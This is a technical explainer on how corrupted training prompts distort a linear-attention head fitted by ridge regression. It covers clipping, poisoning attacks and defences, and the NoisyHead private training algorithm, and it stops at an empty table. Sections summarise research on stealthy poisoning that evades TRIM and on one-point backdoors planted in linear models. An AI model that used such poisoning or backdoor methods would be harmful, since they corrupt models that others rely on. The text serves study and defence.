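# Corrupted training data in ridge-regression pretraining, and how far clipping limits the damage

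## How can pretraining be a ridge regression, and what counts as corrupted data?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. For example, a language model whose prompt holds a few English words with their Italian translations can often translate the next word. Theorists study this ability in a much smaller setting, where the task is linear regression and the model is one simplified layer of a transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models. In that setting, pretraining can be solved exactly as a single ridge regression over all the training prompts. Because ridge regression minimises squared error, a few extreme data points can strongly influence the fit. A handful of corrupted training prompts can therefore shift the weights and worsen later predictions. Clipping, which caps extreme values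 before they enter the fit, is one proposed defence.

### Least squares and the ridge penalty

A prompt might contain three example pairs (x, y), which are (1, 3), (2, 4) and (−1, −1), followed by a query x = 5 whose y is missing. If y is roughly wx for some number w, least squares estimates w by minimising the sum of (y − wx)² over the examples, which gives w = Σxy / Σx². Here Σxy = 3 + 8 + 1 = 12 and Σx² = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so w = 2 and the prediction for the query is 10.

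Ridge regression adds a penalty λw² to that sum. The minimiser becomes Σxy / (Σx² + λ), so λ = 2 gives w = 12/8 = 1.5 and a prediction of 7.5. The penalty pulls w toward zero, which introduces some bias but makes the estimate more stable when examples are few or noisy. When x is a vector with d entries, the ridge estimate is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the matrix X has the x's as its rows, the vector y contains the y's, and I is the identity matrix.

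Regression happens at two levels, which are easy to confuse. Within one prompt, all the pairs share a task vector w (the true coefficients linking x to y), and a good prediction for the query requires something like an estimate of w. The task vector changes from prompt to prompt, but the model uses the same weights for all of them. Pretraining fits those weights by ridge regression, and corrupted prompts can damage this fit.

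### From an attention layer to ⟨Γ, Z⟩

An attention layer scores every column of its input against every other column and mixes the columns according to the scores. Ordinary transformers first pass the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. A linear attention head leaves the softmax out. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, write a prompt of L pairs as a matrix E with d + 1 rows. Each pair fills one column, with xᵢ on top and yᵢ beneath, and the last column holds the query x with a 0 in place of its missing y. The layer's output is

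A = E + (1/L) V E (KE)ᵀ(QE),

where V, K and Q are the trained "value", "key" and "query" matrices. The prediction ŷ is the bottom-right entry of A, the place where the input had the 0.

Most of the parameters never reach that entry. Write M for KᵀQ. Only the bottom row of V matters, because the prediction sits in the bottom row, and only the first d columns of M matter, because the last column of E ends in a zero. Call the bottom row of V (v₂₁ᵀ, v₂₂), and split those columns of M into a d × d block M₁₁ with a row m₂₁ᵀ beneath it. Multiplying out gives

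ŷ = (1/L) [ v₂₂ (Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ) M₁₁ x_query + v₂₂ (Σ yᵢ²) m₂₁ᵀ x_query + v₂₁ᵀ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ) M₁₁ x_query + v₂₁ᵀ (Σ yᵢxᵢ) m₂₁ᵀ x_query ],

where the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ also runs over the query. Now set v₂₁ and m₂₁ to zero. Only the part with M₁₁ and Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ survives, and it rearranges into

ŷ = ⟨Γ, Z⟩, with Γ = v₂₂M₁₁ᵀ and Z = (1/L) x_query Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ.

The angle brackets mean an inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two d × d matrices. The head's prediction is linear in Z, the prompt summary. For the small prompt above, Z = 5 × 12/3 = 20, and the prediction is 20Γ.

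Dropping those parameters seems reasonable. The term containing Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ has no y in it, so it carries no information about the task. The term with both v₂₁ and m₂₁ keeps only the component of Σ yᵢxᵢ along one fixed direction, and Lu and colleagues argue by symmetry that the best v₂₁ is about zero when the data have no special direction. The average of yᵢ² is the same for a task vector w and for −w, so it can't be used to tell which way y moves with x. Lu and colleagues nonetheless keep m₂₁, which adds one column to Γ and to Z. Bonnerjee, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Your Attention?*, drop m₂₁ and work with the d × d form.

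Training dynamics give a stronger justification for discarding v₂₁ and m₂₁. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) analyses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an unlimited supply of prompts. If v₂₁ and m₂₁ start at zero and the other weights start suitably small, the flow reaches a global minimum of the loss where both are still zero. Within this model, discarding them therefore doesn't raise the loss that training reaches, at least when they start at zero.

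### The weights that pretraining looks for

*Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) gives a short argument that Γ should be Σₓ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of x (for x with mean zero, Σₓ is the average of xxᵀ). Since yᵢ is about wᵀxᵢ, the average of yᵢxᵢ is about Σₓw. The right answer for the query is wᵀx_query, so the head has to undo Σₓ. In the small prompt, the average of x² is 2, so Γ = 1/2 and ⟨Γ, Z⟩ = 20/2 = 10, which is the least-squares answer.

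That agreement is exact only because the 1/2 came from the same three examples. A pretrained head has one Γ for all prompts, and a short prompt gives a noisy average of yᵢxᵢ, so the best fixed Γ is smaller than the inverse covariance. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, found it exactly for Gaussian data:

Γ* = [ ((tr Σₓ + σ²/ψ²)/L) I + ((L + 1)/L) Σₓ ]⁻¹.

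Here σ² is the variance of the noise in y, ψ² is the variance of each entry of w, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If L = 3, x has variance 2, and σ² = ψ², then Γ* is 3/11, or about 0.27. With L = 300, it is about 0.496, close to its limit of 1/2 as L grows. When test prompts are about as long as the training prompts, the resulting head nearly matches a ridge regression fitted to each prompt with the best possible penalty, but it can fail to match when the lengths differ a lot.

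Even when trained on clean data, the head cannot recompute the covariance for a new prompt. If the x's in a test prompt have twice the variance they had in training, the average of yᵢxᵢ doubles but Γ stays the same, so the prediction is about twice as large as it should be. Zhang and colleagues proved that this kind of failure persists even after training on prompts with varied covariances, though the failure was less severe in the larger nonlinear transformers they tested. The head stores everything it retains from pretraining in a single matrix, Γ, so damage to that matrix is easy to study.

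### One training prompt is one data point

Pretraining supplies n prompts, each with its own task vector and with the query's true answer attached. Lu and colleagues choose Γ to minimise

Σ_μ (y_query^μ − ⟨Γ, Z^μ⟩)² + (n/d) λ ‖Γ‖²,

where μ numbers the prompts and ‖Γ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Γ. The factor n/d keeps the penalty from fading as the problem grows. This is ordinary ridge regression with an unusual predictor. Flatten each Z into a vector z of d² numbers, and the solution has the same form as before:

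vec(Γ*) = ( (n/d) λ I + Σ_μ z^μ(z^μ)ᵀ )⁻¹ Σ_μ y_query^μ z^μ.

A training prompt with a thousand example pairs is still one data point in this regression, with one predictor, Z, and one response, y_query. Longer prompts make each Z a less noisy summary of its task, but they do not increase n.

A later paper, *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025), uses the same reduction for tasks whose vectors span only a few directions, again treating the attention layer as a linear fit on a d × d feature matrix.

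### How the fit behaves on clean data

Lu and colleagues worked out the test error in the limit of large d, with Gaussian x's, task vectors and noise. The interesting behaviour appears when the number of prompts n grows in proportion to d², while the prompt length L and the number k of distinct training tasks grow in proportion to d. Γ has about d² free entries, so the fit needs about d² data points, which puts n in the tens of thousands at d = 100. Recovering a d-dimensional w from one prompt takes on the order of d pairs, and the training tasks represent the whole range of tasks only if there are on the order of d of them. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations at d = 100 match the formulas closely.

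More training prompts do not always reduce the error. With a vanishing ridge penalty, the error falls as n grows, rises to a peak at n = d², and then falls again, a pattern statisticians call double descent. At the peak, the head can just barely fit every training prompt exactly, including the noise, and doing so requires very large weights. For long prompts and many tasks, the error is 1 − t + ρ/(1 − t) below the peak and ρt/(t − 1) above it, where t is n/d² and ρ is the noise variance. With ρ = 0.01, the error is 0.2 at t = 0.9 and 1.01 at t = 0.99, the same as for a head that always answers zero. The error grows without bound as t approaches 1, but is down to 0.02 by t = 2. A larger ridge penalty flattens the peak.

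Lu and colleagues also distinguished in-context learning from memorising by comparing the error on fresh tasks with the error on tasks from the training set. A large gap means that the head relies on the particular tasks in its training data. When n/d² and L/d are both large, the gap changes sharply at k = d. It is (1 − k/d)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for k below d and zero for k above d, where c is the ratio of n/d² to L/d. The best possible memorising predictor, which assumes that every task comes from the training list, would need a number of tasks exponential in d to close the same gap.

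Much of this also holds in less simplified models. Lu and colleagues used the same regression data, with d between 20 and 80, to train transformers with separate K, Q and V matrices, with softmax, and with up to three blocks that included ordinary neural-network layers. All of them showed double descent. In theory the peak should move as d², and the fitted exponents were 1.87 for full linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, 2.13 for two blocks and 2.08 for three. The models also moved from memorising to in-context learning, at a somewhat smaller number of tasks than the linear theory predicts. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) offers a partial explanation for why the linear results carry over: as prompts get longer, a softmax layer behaves more and more like a linear one. However, the experiments by Lu and colleagues made many passes over a fixed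 set of prompts. Language models mostly train on fresh text, and Lu and colleagues do not expect double descent there.

A follow-up, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025), draws the training and test tasks from different distributions. The error then splits into a general part and a misalignment part, which is large when the test tasks point in directions that were weak or rare in pretraining. In a two-layer softmax transformer, the misalignment measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with error across test distributions, compared with 0.39 for a general-purpose similarity score. When there are few training tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks have can give lower error than pretraining on the test distribution. Since a mismatch can make a head perform badly even when its training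 data is uncorrupted, measuring the damage from corruption requires a clean baseline with the same mismatch.

### What counts as corrupted

A corrupted prompt is a training prompt whose values an error or an adversary has changed. The mildest assumption about the number of corrupted prompts is that there is exactly one. Two training sets are then identical except that one prompt in the second is replaced by a prompt with any content. Bonnerjee and colleagues use this model for their robustness result. The replacement has no size limit, so it can do harm even when n is in the tens of thousands.

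Robust statistics usually allows a fraction η of the data points to be bad, and its models differ in what the adversary knows. *RobustLDS* (2026) describes the usual ones. In Huber's model, each data point independently has probability η of coming from some arbitrary other distribution. In the inlier-outlier model, the adversary chooses which positions to corrupt without looking at the data. Under strong contamination, the adversary reads the whole dataset before rewriting up to a fraction η of it. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) notes that this adversary can also delete the most informative good points, while Huber's can only add bad ones. Huber's model is perhaps the closer fit for scraped web text, where people can publish pages in the hope that a crawler collects them.

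Corruption can affect only the responses y (label corruption) or both x and y (joint corruption). *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for ordinary regression with Gaussian predictors. With p predictors, n data points and noise of standard deviation σ, the best achievable error under Huber's joint contamination is of order σ(√(p/n) + η), and the η term does not shrink as n grows. If the predictors are clean, that term shrinks slowly, by a factor of about √log(nη²/p), because points with large, clean predictors outweigh the bad responses. The estimator that achieves this has to search over every direction in the predictor space, and the paper gives formal evidence that no efficient algorithm can do as well.

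In the pretraining regression, the response is y_query alone, and the y's of the example pairs are part of the predictor, Z. In the small prompt, changing the second pair from (2, 4) to (2, 40) raises Σxy from 12 to 84 and Z from 20 to 140, even though every x stays the same. An adversary who edits only labels can therefore corrupt the predictor. The reassuring results for clean predictors apply, roughly, only when the corruption is confined to the queries' answers.

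Joint corruption is worse, because Z multiplies an x, a y and the query together. If the second pair becomes (20, 40), Z rises to 1,340. If the query also becomes 50, all three numbers are ten times too large and Z rises to 13,400.

Corruption at training time changes Γ, and therefore every prediction the head makes, whereas corruption at test time, such as an attack on the examples in a user's prompt, changes one Z but not Γ.

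### Clipping, projection and differential privacy

Clipping replaces a value outside a bounded set with the nearest value inside it. For a number with threshold C, that means

clip_C(y) = max(−C, min(y, C)),

so with C = 10 a response of 40 becomes 10 and a response of 4 stays as it is. For a vector or matrix the bounded set is usually a ball, and clipping shortens whatever is too long while keeping its direction:

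clip_G(Z) = Z · min(1, G/‖Z‖).

Projection applies the same operation to the weights. If ‖Γ‖ exceeds a radius R after an update, projection multiplies Γ by R/‖Γ‖. NoisyHead, the pretraining algorithm of Bonnerjee and colleagues, uses all three bounds and adds random noise. None of these operations can separate corrupted values from uncorrupted ones. For example, clipping at a threshold of 10 leaves a false response of 9 unchanged, so that response is in-range corruption.

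The noise is there for differential privacy, a guarantee about how much any one training item can affect what comes out. A randomised algorithm 𝒜 is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item and every set S of possible outputs,

P(𝒜(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(𝒜(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

This means that someone who looks at the trained weights can learn very little about whether a given prompt was in the training set. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, an outcome that has a 10 per cent chance under one dataset has at most about an 11 per cent chance under the other. The item here is a whole training prompt, so "differ in one item" matches the model of corruption in which one prompt is replaced, which is why a privacy method is relevant to robustness. The guarantee does not ensure accuracy, since an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns Γ = 0 satisfies it.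 The closed-form ridge solution has no randomness and does not satisfy the guarantee. If replacing a prompt changes Γ at all, an output that was certain becomes impossible, and the inequality then holds only with δ = 1, which guarantees nothing.

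## How far can one corrupted example move a ridge estimate?

One corrupted data point can move a ridge estimate arbitrarily far if its response is unbounded, and an exact formula gives the distance. The formula applies directly to pretraining, where the predictor z is a prompt's flattened summary and the response y is the query's answer.

### Adding one point to the fit

Write the clean estimate as Γ = A⁻¹b. Here b = Σ yᵢzᵢ, and A = Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI is the penalised second-moment matrix, with λ standing for the whole penalty. A new point (z, y) adds yz to b and zzᵀ to A, so the new estimate is

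Γ′ = (A + zzᵀ)⁻¹(b + yz).

The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity in linear algebra, gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

(A + zzᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹zzᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + h), where h = zᵀA⁻¹z.

After substitution most of the terms cancel, which leaves

Γ′ − Γ = A⁻¹z (y − zᵀΓ) / (1 + h).

The factor y − zᵀΓ is the new point's residual, its response minus the clean fit's prediction. h measures how unusual z is compared with the clean data. It grows with the length of z and is also large when z points in a direction where the clean data hardly vary.

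Bonnerjee and colleagues model corruption as replacing a prompt rather than adding one. Replacing a prompt amounts to deleting the clean one and then adding the corrupted one. Deleting a clean prompt can do only limited harm, so any unlimited damage has to come from the addition.

### Large responses, large predictors and the worst mixture

In a one-dimensional example with 1,000 clean points, x has unit variance, the slope is 1 and the penalty is negligible. A and b are then both 1,000, and adding a point (x, y) gives a slope of (1,000 + xy)/(1,000 + x²).

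If x stays fixed, the shift grows in proportion to the residual. Adding (1, −1,000) lowers the slope to 0, and adding (1, −1,000,000) lowers it to about −998. Clipping works very well here. With a threshold of 3, the point (1, −1,000) becomes (1, −3) and the slope is about 0.996.

A large predictor with a fixed response pulls the slope toward zero. Adding (100, 0) gives a slope of about 0.09, and (1,000, 0) gives about 0.001, but no point with y = 0 can make the slope negative. The line flattens because squared error forces it to pass close to such a distant point. In several dimensions, as z grows along a direction u with y held fixed, the fitted weight along u goes to zero, and the weights in correlated directions change with it. Clipping the response leaves (100, 0) unchanged because its response is already 0, but clipping x to 3 restores the slope to about 0.991.

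For a given extreme response, a predictor of moderate size shifts the estimate most. With y = −1,000, a point at x = 1 moves the slope from 1 to 0 and a point at x = 1,000 moves it to about −1, but a point at x = 33 moves it to about −15.3. When x is small, the response has little effect on the slope, and when x is very large, a small slope is enough to fit the response. When zᵀΓ is small relative to y, the largest shift along any direction occurs at h = 1.

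An honest mistake can produce the large-predictor case in pretraining. Suppose someone records one prompt in the wrong units, so that every x and y in it, including the query and its answer, is ten times too large. The pairs still obey y = wx, so nothing inside the prompt looks wrong. But Z, a product of three such numbers, is 1,000 times too large, while the response is only ten times too large. Suppose also that Γ is a single number, and that fitting it to 1,000 clean prompts with Z of typical size 1 gives Γ = 1. Adding the bad prompt reduces Γ to about 0.011. A head with d² weights would lose the fit along only one of d² directions.

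The formula also implies a limit on the harm to predictions. Let r be the corrupted point's residual under the clean fit. Averaged over the n clean training points, the squared change in the predictions is at most h r²/(n(1 + h)²), which can't exceed r²/(4n). With 10,000 prompts, a mean squared change of 1 requires a residual of at least 200, and a residual of 6 can cause a change of at most 0.0009. One corrupted prompt is therefore nearly harmless if its residual is small. The residual depends on the response, the prompt summary and the weights, all of which NoisyHead bounds.

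### Leverage, influence and breakdown

Statisticians have studied the same problem with three measures. Leverage is the pull that a point has on the fit because of its predictor alone. After the new point joins, the fitted value at z is

(1 − H) zᵀΓ + H y, where H = h/(1 + h).

H is the point's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1. In the example, it is 0.001 for a point at x = 1 and 0.91 for a point at x = 100. The most damaging points have a leverage of about one half. High leverage also makes a bad point harder to detect by its residual. Including the point in the fit multiplies its residual by 1 − H, so the residual of (100, 0) goes from −100 to about −9.

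With a negligible penalty, the average leverage in a full-rank fit is the number of weights divided by the number of data points. That is 1/1,000 in the example, but it can be much higher in pretraining. Γ has about d² weights, so the average leverage is about one half at n = 2d², where Lu and colleagues' clean error is already low. An ordinary prompt then has about the leverage at which corruption does the most damage, and an adversary can cause a large shift by changing only the answer to that prompt's query.

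The influence function describes how an estimate responds when a vanishingly small share of the data moves to one chosen point. Öllerer, Croux and Alfons (2015), in *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators*, derived it for ridge regression. In the notation used here, it is

IF(z, y) = (M + 2λI)⁻¹ [ (y − zᵀΓ) z + M · bias ],

where M is the average of zzᵀ over the clean data, the bias is the ridge estimate minus the true weights, and λ is now a penalty per data point. The bias term is the same for every corrupted point. The other term grows without limit in both y and z, and Öllerer and colleagues conclude that ridge regression is not robust to outliers of any kind.

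Dividing the influence function by n gives the approximate shift from one point among n. For (1, −1,000), the approximation is −1.001 and the true shift is −1. For (100, 0), the approximation is −10 but the true shift is −0.91, because the influence function has no 1 + h in the denominator. The influence function therefore approximates the effect of extreme responses well, but greatly overstates the effect of one extreme predictor in a finite dataset.

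Replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss removes part of the problem. The Huber loss grows quadratically for small residuals but only linearly for large ones, so the influence function is bounded in y but still unbounded in z. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) finds the same pattern in a broader family of linear models, where high-leverage points can have a large effect even though the response's influence is bounded.

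The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For ridge regression on n examples it is 1/n, because corrupting one response is enough. Öllerer and colleagues cite the same figure for the lasso, which penalises the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, and for a version of the lasso that minimises absolute errors. Least trimmed squares, which fits only the points with the smallest residuals, has a high breakdown point.

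### Why the penalty doesn't solve the problem

The penalty increases A, which reduces the shift for a given residual. In the example, λ = 1,000 lowers the clean slope from 1 to 0.5, and adding (1, −1,000) then moves it by 0.5 instead of 1. An adversary can restore the old shift by doubling the response. In one dimension, the worst shift for a large response y is about |y|/(2√A). Offsetting a tenfold increase in y therefore requires a hundredfold increase in A, which would reduce the clean slope in the example from 1 to 0.01.

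A larger penalty increases the influence of some points. Without a penalty, adding (100, 200) moves the slope from 1 to 1.91. With λ = 1,000, it moves the slope from 0.5 to 1.75. This shift is larger because shrinking the weights increases the point's residual, although the final slope is somewhat closer to the true one. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) reports a similar effect for a method that estimates means and covariances robustly before a ridge step. In that method, the robust estimates limit the influence, and raising the penalty doesn't always reduce it.

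A ridge penalty guarantees a bound on the estimate when the responses are also bounded. Every ridge estimate Γ fitted without an intercept satisfies ‖Γ‖ ≤ ‖y‖/(2√λ), where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared responses. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) similarly derive limits on the weights of a poisoned ridge model in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, assuming that all responses lie between 0 and 1. So if responses are clipped and the penalty is fixed and positive, no amount of corruption can make the estimate arbitrarily large. The breakdown point is then uninformative, because a bounded estimate can still be useless.

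### Poisoned regressions on real data

The formula covers one point of any size, whereas experiments on data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, usually study many points of ordinary size. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) ran an influential early set of these experiments on ordinary least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. Their three datasets covered patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. Each experiment started from 1,400 records, and poisoned points made up between 4 and 20 per cent of the training set.

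The attacker aimed to make predictions worse in general and searched for the points that would raise the error most. For ridge regression on the house data, the mean squared error rose to about 60 times its clean value. The largest increase across all the models and datasets was about 156-fold. On the warfarin data, with 20 per cent poison, the ridge-predicted dose changed by at least 151 per cent for half of the patients and by at least 460 per cent for a tenth. The attacks did less damage on the loan data, perhaps because a linear model already fitted them poorly.

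An attacker does not need the exact training set. Jagielski and colleagues also built attacks from substitute data and tested them on the real model. For ridge regression, a simple attack that used only summary statistics of the data kept between 89 and 99 per cent of its effect. The stronger, optimised attack did slightly better on two of the datasets than when it was built from the real training data, but on the house data it lost about half its effect.

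All of the variables in these experiments, including the poisoned ones, lay between 0 and 1, so clipping to that range would have changed nothing. The damage came from the combined effect of many in-range points, rather than from a single enormous value as in the one-point example.

### Trimming, and the problem of the unknown rate

Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, is designed to exclude the poisoned points. It first fits the regression to a random subset of the data, as large as the clean data is expected to be. It then computes every point's residual, keeps the points with the smallest residuals, and refits. It repeats these steps until the error on the kept points stops falling.

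TRIM brought the error to within 1 per cent of the unpoisoned model's in all the ridge and lasso experiments. Older methods did much worse. For ridge regression on the house data, random sample consensus, which fits random subsets and looks for one that most points agree with, had an error 4.66 times the unpoisoned model's. Huber regression's error was more than three times that of the undefended ridge model.

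Jagielski and colleagues also proved a guarantee for TRIM. Let α be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. If TRIM finds the best possible subset, its model has a mean squared error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's training loss on at least a fraction 1 − α of the clean points. For α = 0.2, that factor is 1.25. The assumption is strong, because TRIM finds only a local optimum and no efficient method is known for finding the global one. For ridge regression, the training loss also includes the penalty, which loosens the guarantee.

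In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) objected that the TRIM experiments had given the algorithm the true poisoning rate, which a real defender doesn't know. They poisoned the same three datasets at 4 per cent and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10 per cent. Test error rose when the guess was too low, because poisoned points stayed in the data, and also when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean points.

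Their alternative, iTrim, runs TRIM at a series of assumed rates and tracks the training error. The error falls steeply while poisoned points remain and then flattens out, and iTrim selects the rate at which it flattens. With 2 per cent poison in the warfarin data, ridge regression's mean absolute error rose 29 per cent, from 8.49 to 10.99, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. The poison also left about 22 per cent fewer patients with an acceptable predicted dose, meaning one within 20 per cent of the correct dose. The dataset came from 59 contributors, so 2 per cent is roughly one contributor's share. Across 26 datasets, iTrim did better than TRIM run at an assumed rate of 14 per cent.

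Huber regression did well in these tests. Its error on the poisoned warfarin data rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, whereas in 2018 it had sometimes been worse than no defence. Judging by the influence function, this may be because the Huber loss limits the influence of the response but not that of the predictors. Müller and colleagues used an attack that kept real predictors and changed only the responses, while the 2018 attacks also chose the predictors. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two studies also differed in other ways, including the poisoning rate.

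*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a stronger attack and another defence. The attack is designed to raise the error on the whole training set, including the poisoned points. At a 20 per cent poisoning rate, the reported error for ridge regression was 0.10 on the house data, compared with 0.07 for the 2018 attack, and 0.15 on bicycle-rental data, compared with 0.036. Poisoned points that the model fits badly add to this error, so a higher figure needn't mean equally greater harm to predictions on clean data.

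The defence, Proda, draws many small random groups of points, enough that at least one group is almost certain to be clean. It fits a regression to each group, gathers the points closest to each fit, refits, and keeps the result with the lowest error. Wen and colleagues note that TRIM could in principle take exponentially many steps, though Jagielski and colleagues saw it finish within a few dozen. Proda can also require a lot of computation, because each group must contain more points than the model has features. If 20 per cent of the points are poisoned and each group has 50 points, Proda needs about 800,000 groups by its own formula. Wen and colleagues tested it on only three to eight features per dataset. Even a small attention head with d = 10 has 100 weights, which would require tens of billions of groups.

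### Results from 2025 and 2026

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues strengthened the attacks on ridge regression by optimising categorical features, such as a house's neighbourhood, which earlier methods had left fixed or rounded. They trained on 300 records and tested on 500. With all features in use, the test error on house prices rose from 0.0125 at 4 per cent poison to 0.0304 at 20 per cent, and on health data it rose from 0.0042 to 0.0257. These errors were only 1 to 6 per cent higher than those from an earlier attack, but the gap grew to between 11 and 31 per cent on the house data with a small fixed penalty of 0.1. The size of the penalty therefore matters in practice, even though the penalty alone does not cap the damage.

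Attackers who try to avoid detection are the more serious challenge to trimming. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed attacks that give up some damage to keep the poisoned points closer to the clean data, and tested them on ridge regression with four real datasets. The stealthier attacks did less harm to an undefended model, but they evaded TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a method that looks for outliers among the points' gradients. Under the stealthiest attacks, the model had a higher error with most defences than with none.

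TRIM relies on poisoned points having larger residuals than clean ones. Enough poison can pull the fit so far that the clean points have the larger residuals, and TRIM then discards those instead. In a synthetic example, it began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24 per cent of the data, even though it was given their exact number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear regression and rejects points outside a band around its predictions. Conflicting data widen the band, and the defender doesn't have to guess a poisoning rate. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences once poison exceeded roughly 20 to 30 per cent, and was about level with them when there was less poison and the attack was not stealthy.

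These experiments all used ordinary tabular data, and pretraining would make trimming harder. If the subset that TRIM keeps has no more prompts than Γ has weights, a head with a negligible penalty can generally fit every prompt in it exactly. All the subset's residuals are then zero, and TRIM stops with the random subset it started from, including any poisoned prompts. Using twice as many prompts as weights avoids this, but the average leverage is still one half, so a typical prompt's residual is only about half what it would be if that prompt were left out of the fit.

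A backdoor attack aims to make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, rather than to raise its general error. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one training point can be enough to plant a backdoor in a regularised linear model. The attacker needs to know general facts, such as the size of the training set and the range of the data, but not the individual training points. For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the trained model. The poisoned response can lie within the normal range, so clipping responses would not remove the point, although a limit on predictors might. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether outlier filters would catch it.

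The backdoor has little effect on clean predictions, and none if the clean data have no component in the direction it uses. The shift formula is consistent with this, since A is small in directions where the clean data hardly vary, so a point there has high leverage. Pretraining on tasks that span only a few directions could leave parts of Γ exposed in this way, and testing on clean prompts of the same kind would not reveal the damage.

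## How does NoisyHead clip, and what does its privacy guarantee add?

NoisyHead replaces the closed-form ridge solution with a fixed number of noisy gradient steps and bounds every quantity that a training prompt contributes to a step. These bounds limit how far one prompt can move the weights. The noise hides the remaining movement, which makes the algorithm differentially private but less accurate.

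### The algorithm step by step

The user chooses the thresholds C, G and R, a step size η₀, a number of steps T, a ridge penalty λ per prompt, and the privacy parameters ε and δ. With N training prompts (N is the n of the earlier formulas), Bonnerjee and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows:

1. Clip each response to [−C, C].
2. Build each prompt's summary Z, and shorten it to length G if it is longer.
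3. Take one gradient step on the ridge loss, which moves Γ a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise to every entry of Γ.
5. If ‖Γ‖ now exceeds R, shrink Γ back to length R.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat T times. In symbols, one round is

Γ_{t+1} = clip_R( Γ_t − η₀ [ (1/N) Σ_μ (⟨Γ_t, Z^μ⟩ − y^μ) Z^μ + λΓ_t ] + noise ),

where Z^μ and y^μ are the clipped summary and the clipped answer to the query.

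The algorithm never clips an individual x. If one x in a prompt of a thousand pairs is a million times too large, that pair dominates the average in Z. Step 2 then shortens Z to length G but keeps its direction, which comes almost entirely from the bad pair.

### How much one prompt can change a step

One prompt contributes η₀(y − ⟨Γ, Z⟩)Z/N to the gradient step. The prediction ⟨Γ, Z⟩ has size at most ‖Γ‖‖Z‖ ≤ RG, and the response y has size at most C, so the residual has size at most C + RG. Since ‖Z‖ is at most G, the contribution has norm at most η₀G(C + RG)/N.

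Replacing a prompt removes one such contribution and adds another, and in the worst case the two point in opposite directions. Two steps that start from the same Γ, on training sets that differ in one prompt, can therefore differ by at most

Δ = 2η₀G(C + RG)/N.

The penalty term is the same in both, so it cancels. Δ, called the sensitivity of the step, would be infinite if the query's answer, the summary or the weights were unbounded, so the argument needs all three thresholds.

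Take a head with a single weight, as in the earlier examples, with 1,000 clean prompts, Z of typical size 1, and a clean weight of 1. If C = G = 3, R = 2, and the clean prompts lie inside these thresholds, then Δ = 2η₀ × 3 × (3 + 6)/1,000 = 0.054η₀, whatever the replacement prompt contains.

### Scaling the noise

A step is differentially private if the noise is large enough relative to Δ. NoisyHead divides its privacy budget equally, so each of the T steps gets ε/T and δ/T. With the textbook formula for Gaussian noise, the standard deviation in each entry of Γ is

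σ = Δ (T/ε) √(2 log(1.25T/δ)).

The guarantees for the T steps add up to (ε, δ) for the whole run. The noise variance in each step therefore grows as T², apart from a logarithmic factor. With T = 140, ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise in every entry has a standard deviation σ of about 1,010 times Δ, the largest change that one prompt could make to the step.

Taking smaller steps doesn't avoid this problem. Halving η₀ halves Δ, but the descent then needs about twice as many steps, which brings σ back to roughly its old value. The noise also accumulates over about twice as many steps.

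Adding up the ε's is valid but requires more noise than necessary, because the privacy losses of many noisy steps partly average out. Concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the definition that accounts for this averaging, would give the same overall guarantee with noise of about 72Δ per step instead of 1,010Δ, and the standard deviation would grow as √T rather than T.

### Why training must stop early

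Without noise, each step would shrink the distance to the ridge solution by a roughly constant factor, so the descent error would fall exponentially with the number of steps, T. But a larger T requires more noise in every step.

The one-weight example shows the trade-off. Increase the number of prompts to 100,000, start from Γ = 0, and use η₀ = 0.5, ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The descent then halves the remaining error at each step. Ignoring the projection, the expected squared error of the weight is:

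| Steps T | From stopping early | From noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
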